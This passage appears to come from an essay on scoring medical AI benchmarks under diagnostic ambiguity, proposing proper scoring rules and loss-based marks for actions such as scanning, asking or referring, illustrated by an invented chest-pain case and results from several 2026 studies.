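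An ambiguous case would leave even a perfect reader in doubt. Suppose 70% of patients whose scans show a certain pattern have tuberculosis and 30% have sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can look similar. Any reader, however skilled, should then be 70% confident that a patient with that pattern has tuberculosis.

A model can handle hard cases with a settled answer well and ambiguous cases badly. For example, a model that states 95% confidence whenever it recognises every finding in a scan, and otherwise says "I don't know", could be perfectly calibrated on the settled cases but 25 points overconfident on the tuberculosis pattern. A benchmark without ambiguous cases, like the trimmed sets of lung nodules, could not detect this overconfidence.

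Because the selection rules required an unambiguous diagnosis, the researchers could attribute a wrong answer to the reader and did not need a panel vote. But the rules also excluded the two types of case in which doubt is most useful: those in which several diagnoses fit and the reader should list them, and those in which the reader should ask for a second scan.

Version 2.0 still marks each diagnosis as right or wrong, and allowing "I don't know" does not give credit for partial knowledge. For the tuberculosis pattern, a reader who has narrowed the choice to two diseases would score zero by declining, the same as a reader who has no idea. With equal gains and losses, the best strategy is to name tuberculosis with full confidence every time, for an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points per case. If a later biopsy supplied the answers, the scale with growing losses would instead reward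 a model for choosing level 3, which accurately reports a 70% chance. Ambiguous cases can therefore be scored without a panel vote when patients' outcomes are known, if the scoring rule is proper and there are enough cases to average out luck.

A penalty for wrong answers also gives a model no reason to ask for missing information. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They say their framework does not cover such errors, because nobody can identify them from the question and answer alone. The same problem arises when a model is given a scan without the patient's history.

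The experts scored 988.7 points, less than half the maximum, either because the scans were hard or because some scans were too ambiguous to settle the diagnosis. The total score does not distinguish between these explanations, but reporting scores separately by how much the radiologists agreed on each scan would help.

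## What the cases share and a common way to score doubt

The eight cases differ in where the ambiguity lies and in how much of it reaches the score.

| Case | Where the ambiguity lies | What designers did with it | Answer key | What the score can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | The scan does not settle whether a nodule is cancer | Usually deleted nodules rated indeterminate | Average of radiologists' ratings | Accuracy on nodules that look clear |
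| Skin photographs | Several conditions fit the photograph | Kept dermatologists' ranked lists | Many keys sampled from those lists | How far accuracy depends on the panel |
| Chest X-rays | Radiologists split on a finding | Sorted or weighted X-rays by their votes | Majority vote or vote shares | Failures on clear X-rays that an overall score can hide |
| Exam questions and solved cases | Little remains | Chose questions and cases with a known answer | Examiners' answer or final diagnosis | Knowledge, and calibration on settled questions |
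| Altered questions and incomplete records | A fact or the right option is missing | Created the gap on purpose | The known gap, or a clinical rule | Whether a model withholds an answer when it should |
| Script concordance tests | Specialists differ on how much a new fact matters | Gave partial credit for minority answers | Panel's votes | Whether a model reacts to evidence about as strongly as specialists |
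| Urgency of care | Physicians differ on how soon a patient needs care | Scored disputed cases separately | Physicians' ratings | Accuracy on agreed cases, and spread of answers on disputed ones |
| Radiology's Last Exam | Mostly in the reader, because the scans are hard | Let models state confidence or answer "I don't know" | One diagnosis per scan | Whether confidence matches a model's own errors |

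None of these tests scores both the probabilities a model gives to the possible diagnoses and its choice of what to do next. A patient needs both to be right, but a model can give a dangerous disease a realistic probability and still advise the patient to stay at home, or order the correct scan while being far too confident about what it will show.

### Marking probabilities and actions

A single scheme could cover all eight cases. Each case would need:

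- the information x that the model receives, such as a history and test results
- a reference distribution q, which gives the probability q(y) of each diagnosis y for patients with that information
- a set of permitted actions, such as making a diagnosis, listing the possibilities, asking a question, ordering a test or referring the patient
- a loss L(a, y) for each action a and true diagnosis y, which combines harm, delay and expense.

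The model returns a probability p(y) for each diagnosis and chooses one action. A proper scoring rule S marks the probabilities, averaged over the reference distribution:

probability penalty = Σ q(y) S(p, y), summed over the diagnoses y.

With two diagnoses and the Brier score, let p and q be the model's probability and the reference probability for one of them. The penalty is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

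The term q(1 − q) is the same for every model, so comparisons depend only on (p − q)², the squared gap between the model's probability and the reference.

The action's mark is its expected loss above that of the best available action b:

excess loss = Σ q(y) L(a, y) − min over b of Σ q(y) L(b, y).

The best action has an excess loss of zero, even for a patient who turns out to be unlucky.

The two marks are related. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates the old result that a scoring rule is proper exactly when, for some set of losses, it measures the loss from taking the best action under the stated probabilities. But a model may not take the best action under its own probabilities, so a benchmark needs to mark both the probabilities and the action.

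### A patient with chest pain

Suppose a woman develops chest pain the day after moving furniture and a week after a long flight. Among patients with the same history and examination findings, 70% have a strained muscle and 30% have a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. The numbers in this example are invented.

Sending home someone with an embolism carries a penalty of 100. Giving blood thinners to someone who has only a strain carries a penalty of 20, because the drugs can cause bleeding. A scan always gives the right diagnosis, but carries a penalty of 5 for radiation, delay and expense. Referral to an emergency doctor, who orders the same scan, carries a penalty of 8.

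The model can also ask whether one of her legs is swollen, which adds 1 to the total. Half of patients with an embolism would say yes, and so would a tenth of those with a strain. The probability of an embolism would rise to 68% after a yes and fall to 19% after a no. A scan would be the best next step after either answer, so asking first brings the total to 6.

Finally, the model can list both diagnoses and leave the decision to her. If half of such patients get a scan and half stay at home, the average loss is 2.5 for a strain and 52.5 for an embolism.

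| Action | Loss if strain | Loss if embolism | Expected loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a scan | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ask about the leg, then scan | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Refer to an emergency doctor | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Diagnose embolism and treat | 20 | 0 | 14 | 9 |
| List both and leave it to the patient | 2.5 | 52.5 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Diagnose muscle strain and send home | 0 | 100 | 30 | 25 |

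Scoring by accuracy favours the action at the bottom of the table. If the key is the most likely diagnosis, "muscle strain" gets full marks, and if the key is the later outcome, that answer is right 70% of the time. A scan scores zero with either key because it is not a diagnosis.

The two marks also help locate a fault. A model that gives a 2% chance of embolism and sends the patient home has a squared gap of 0.08 and an excess loss of 25. With an estimate of 30% and the same decision, the gap would be zero but the excess loss would still be 25, so the fault would lie in the choice of action rather than the estimate.

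### When the best action changes

The best action depends on the losses, so the next table varies the losses for a missed embolism and for a scan. When the loss for a scan changes, the loss for any action that includes a scan changes by the same amount, so referral always has a loss 3 higher than a scan. The other losses stay the same.

| Loss for a missed embolism | Loss for a scan | Best action | Expected loss |
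|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | Scan | 5.0 |
| 100 | 12 | Ask about the leg, then treat if yes and scan if no | 11.8 |
| 100 | 16 | Treat at once | 14.0 |
| 16 | 5 | Ask about the leg, then scan if yes and send home if no | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5 | Send home | 3.0 |

If a scan carries a penalty of 5, sending the patient home, which is the answer accuracy favours, is the best choice only when the penalty for missing a possibly fatal embolism is below 14, less than three times that of a scan. The question about her leg is worth asking only when the answer could change what happens next.

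The probabilities matter too, but they need not be exact. With the original losses, a scan is better than sending the patient home if the chance of an embolism is above 5%, and better than immediate treatment if it is below 75%. The scan would therefore still be the best action if a panel had put the chance at 20% or 45% instead of 30%. In *Pandora's Regret*, Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of threshold analysis in medicine to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer.

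Researchers have begun to test the choice of action directly. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of the information about each of 50 synthetic patients. At each level, the models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. At least two of them chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information half the time even when it had all of it, though the prompt did not state that no more was available.

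Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same situations with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Options | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 78 | 30 | 92 |

The study had no agreed best action for each situation, so Yang and Wu could describe this as a trade-off but could not judge whether it was worthwhile. Assigning a loss to each outcome would settle that. Suppose a case without a diagnosis has a loss of 1 and a wrong diagnosis has a loss of w. The total loss is 63 + 32w with two options and 92 + 30w with three, so three options are better only if w is above 14.5. That threshold is very rough, because a difference of two wrong diagnoses could easily be due to chance.

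### Where the reference distribution comes from

The chest-pain example took q as given. A real benchmark would have to get it from later outcomes, a specialist panel or a rule applied to the missing data.

Later outcomes are suitable for scoring reducible uncertainty that time or a further test resolves, such as whether a patient has an embolism. Each patient supplies only one outcome, but that is enough if there are many patients. If 30 of 100 similar patients turn out to have an embolism, a model that assigns each a 30% probability has a Brier score of 0.21, and a model that assigns each 0% scores 0.30. The formula gives the same penalties when q is known to be 30%.

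A single outcome doesn't reliably show whether a decision was sensible, because sending home all 100 patients would look right 70 times. Under the scoring principles in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a method for auditing clinical AI, reviewers must judge each decision by the evidence available at that point, so earlier doubt does not count as an error just because the diagnosis later became clear. Outcomes can also be missing for exactly the patients who matter. Someone sent home without a scan may never get a diagnosis, and once a surgeon has removed a low-grade carcinoma in situ, nobody can learn whether it would have harmed the patient.

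A specialist panel suits both that kind of irreducible uncertainty and findings near the boundary between two categories. Designers should ask the panel for probabilities as well as votes. If ten doctors each put the chance of an embolism at 30%, they would all vote for muscle strain, and votes alone would make q 100% strain. Sending the patient home would then have an excess loss of zero, and the scan an excess loss of 5. Averaging the doctors' probabilities would keep the chance of an embolism at 30%.

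A small panel gives only a rough estimate of wider expert opinion, and some disagreement comes from inconsistency or unclear wording rather than clinical doubt. Adding an adjudicator does not solve these problems. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* recommends counting the adjudicator's label as one more expert's opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

A rule suits cases where a fact is missing and a guideline fixes the decision. For the 72-year-old with pneumonia and no urea result, the rule shows that the severity score could fall on either side of the threshold, but it does not give a probability. Designers could estimate one from complete records. If 40% of otherwise similar patients had high urea, q would be 40%. Without such records, a benchmark could still grade the recommended action, because "get the urea result" is a good answer over a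 wide range of probabilities.

### Who should set the losses

The reference distribution is a matter of fact, even when it is hard to estimate, but the losses are value judgements, so the people who live with the consequences should choose them. Patients and clinicians could agree on default losses for each type of case, and a hospital could replace these with its own. Developers should not choose the losses for a test of their own models, because they could pick values that favour those models.

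The choice can change which model looks best. When Linzmayer and colleagues had models choose a letter for the clear cases, Claude Opus 4.7 was too urgent in 7.7% of them and too mild in 7.1%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 18.2% and 2.5%. Suppose advice that is too mild costs w times as much as advice that is too urgent, however many levels off it is. The losses per 100 cases are then

Claude Opus 4.7: 7.7 + 7.1w

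Gemini 2.5 Pro: 18.2 + 2.5w.

Claude has the lower loss only when w is below about 2.3. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit (w = 10), Gemini's loss is much lower, at 43 against Claude's 79, although Gemini is six points less accurate.

For some decisions, even a default set that patients and clinicians agreed on would be wrong for many individuals. One woman with low-grade carcinoma in situ may fear surgery more than a small risk of cancer, and another may fear the cancer more. A benchmark could include each woman's preferences in x and check whether the model's recommendation changes.

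### Doubt expressed in words

Doctors and chatbots usually express doubt in phrases such as "possible pneumonia" rather than in percentages. To score these phrases, benchmark designers have to convert them into numbers. If readers take "an embolism is possible" to mean anything from 10% to 50%, the squared gap for the chest-pain patient is between 0 and 0.04. Designers could report that range, or require a number beside the words and check that the two agree.

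Even telling whether a model has declined to answer can be difficult. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) scored the language model OLMo 3 in two ways, and the results differed by 0.309 at a 75% confidence threshold. Most of that gap, 0.273, came from a rule that counted a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contained an abstention phrase.

Words of doubt can also disappear when a model rewrites a document. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) built a benchmark from 1,200 hospital notes, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program found 9,184 statements in these documents and sorted the statements into five levels.

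| Level | Typical wording | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear" | 467 |
| Only under investigation | "rule out" | 706 |

Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. Du and colleagues looked for each finding in each new version and compared its level of certainty with that in the original.

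| Result | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to preserve uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding still mentioned | 33–55% | 37–68% |
| Of those, same level of certainty | 34–46% | 43–63% |
| Of those, turned into a definite statement | 38–45% | 24–40% |
| Of those, made less certain | 1–2% | 1–2% |

Almost all the errors overstated certainty. Plain-language versions for patients were worse than summaries for clinicians, and patients are less able to check the original evidence. The outputs still scored about 82% on a standard measure of textual similarity, so the problem was not visible in that score.

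When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash single statements and asked for the level of certainty, it was right 78% of the time, so the models' failure was not simply an inability to understand hedges. The model had most trouble with "possible", which it often had to distinguish from "probable".

The exact rates are uncertain. Two reviewers found that the program extracted statements correctly only 82% of the time, and about a third of the statements express no doubt, because they record that a finding is absent. The three models are also small or fairly old by late 2026. Still, noisy labels would be a more likely explanation if the errors ran in both directions.

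These results mean that a benchmark needs to score a model's probabilities separately from its final message. If a model states a 30% chance of embolism when asked but tells the patient "you have a muscle strain", the patient doesn't learn that an embolism is possible.

### When referral helps

The loss for "refer" depends on how well the person who receives the case performs. Suppose an AI system is confident about 80 of 100 patients and unsure about the other 20.

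| Patients | AI correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80, AI confident | 95% | 90% |
| 20, AI unsure | 50% | 70% |

The AI alone gets 86 of 100 patients right. If it refers the 20 doubtful ones to doctors, the team gets 90 right. If it refers all 100, the total falls back to 86, because the doctors do worse than the AI on the patients it was confident about.

In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (2024), Konuk, Welch and colleagues found this pattern with ultrasound images of ovarian tumours. The images came from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries, and tissue examination provided the correct diagnoses. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the images, with about 14 opinions per patient, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened if the AI had answered when its certainty was above a threshold and a doctor had answered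 otherwise.

They measured the error rate of the whole team at each level of coverage τ:

joint risk(τ) = errors by the AI on cases it keeps + errors by doctors on cases it refers,

with both counts divided by the total number of patients. A common alternative counts only the AI's errors on the cases it keeps. That measure usually improves as the AI refers more cases, so it can make referring everyone look ideal.

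When the AI kept the best share of cases and referred the rest to doctors, every combination of the two did better than either alone. Referring more patients than that made results worse. The best share varied widely with the method of measuring certainty, and for patients like those in the training data, it was 60% with one method and 95% with another. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the AI and doctors together had an F1 score about four points higher than either alone, and the doctors spent 75% less time.

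These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Konuk and colleagues chose the best threshold after seeing the test results, and they warn that a threshold set on familiar data may not suit a new hospital. The doctors also read the images without knowing that an AI was unsure about them, and knowing this might change how they read. A benchmark that scores referral should therefore publish the whole curve, along with the doctors' results on the referred cases.

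### Cost, arbitrary losses and vague answers

The most practical objection is the time it would take physicians. The urgency benchmark needed 3,375 ratings from 20 emergency physicians, or about 169 each, and those physicians gave only a level of urgency. Asking for probabilities and losses as well would take longer.

But a benchmark needs panels only where q cannot be taken from an outcome or a rule, and it can use the same set of losses for every case of the same type. A designer could keep a large set of consensus cases with ordinary labels and add 100 ambiguous cases, each judged by 15 experts. That would take 1,500 judgements, less than half as many as the urgency benchmark. However, the designer would first have to find the ambiguous cases, and 100 of them could distinguish only between models that differ clearly.

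Critics can also object that the losses are arbitrary. Nobody can prove that a missed embolism is 20 times as bad as a scan. However, familiar scores contain losses too, as Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, demonstrate for a choice between treating and not treating. Let

c = cost of needless treatment / (cost of needless treatment + cost of a missed disease).

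Treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease is above a threshold, c. If needless treatment has a loss of 20 and a missed disease has a loss of 100, c is 17%. Scoring by accuracy is the same as setting c at 50%, which makes the two errors equally bad. The Brier score averages over all values of c from 0% to 100%, so it gives equal weight to settings where needless treatment is the worse error and settings where a missed disease is worse.

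Schneider and colleagues propose averaging only over plausible losses, with more weight on the likelier ones. Suppose the true chance of disease is 30%, and one model estimates 10% and another 50%. Their Brier scores are equal on average, because both are 20 points off. If doctors think c lies somewhere between 5% and 25%, treatment is always right for this patient. The 50% estimate would lead them to treat across the whole range, while the 10% estimate would lead them to wrongly withhold treatment across three-quarters of it.

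In their experiments, scores of this kind still ranked models usefully when the assumed losses were badly wrong. Evidence from real decisions is more limited. In a test on a wind farm's bids, their scores' ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ranking by profit, although calibration error did worse, at −0.24. Their other two case studies concerned lending, so the method still needs testing on medical decisions.

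*Pandora's Regret* uses the same idea for a doctor who tests possible diagnoses one at a time. It is cheapest on average to start with the diagnosis that has the highest probability relative to the cost of its test. The score is based on the expected cost of the tests done before the right one, averaged over many possible test costs. For each wrong diagnosis, let r be the probability of the true diagnosis divided by that of the wrong one. The penalty is

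3 − 2r if r is at most 1, and 1/r² if r is above 1.

The final score is the average of these penalties, divided by 3. Suppose two models both give the true disease a 40% chance. The first gives two other diseases 30% each, and the second gives them 59% and 1%. Log loss, a proper scoring rule that counts only the probability of the true disease, gives both models the same score. Pandora's Regret gives them 0.19 and 0.27, because a doctor using the second model would usually start with the wrong test. Across 597 medical image classifiers, Flores and colleagues found that scores of this type predicted the cost of reaching a diagnosis better than standard scores did. The basic version assumes that every test is conclusive, but many are not.

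This scoring penalizes vague answers. A model that always states 50% has a squared gap of 0.04 for the chest-pain patient, but 0.24 for a patient whose chance of an embolism is only 1%. A model that lists both diagnoses without a next step has an excess loss of 12.5 in the example.

A model that orders a scan for everyone is harder to catch, because a scan is the best action for the ambiguous patient. It fails only if the benchmark also includes clear cases. For a patient with a 1% chance of embolism, the expected loss is 1 for sending them home and 5 for a scan, so scanning has an excess loss of 4. In a test with 90 such patients and 10 like the woman with chest pain, scanning everyone is worse than sending everyone home, with a total excess loss of 360 compared with 250.
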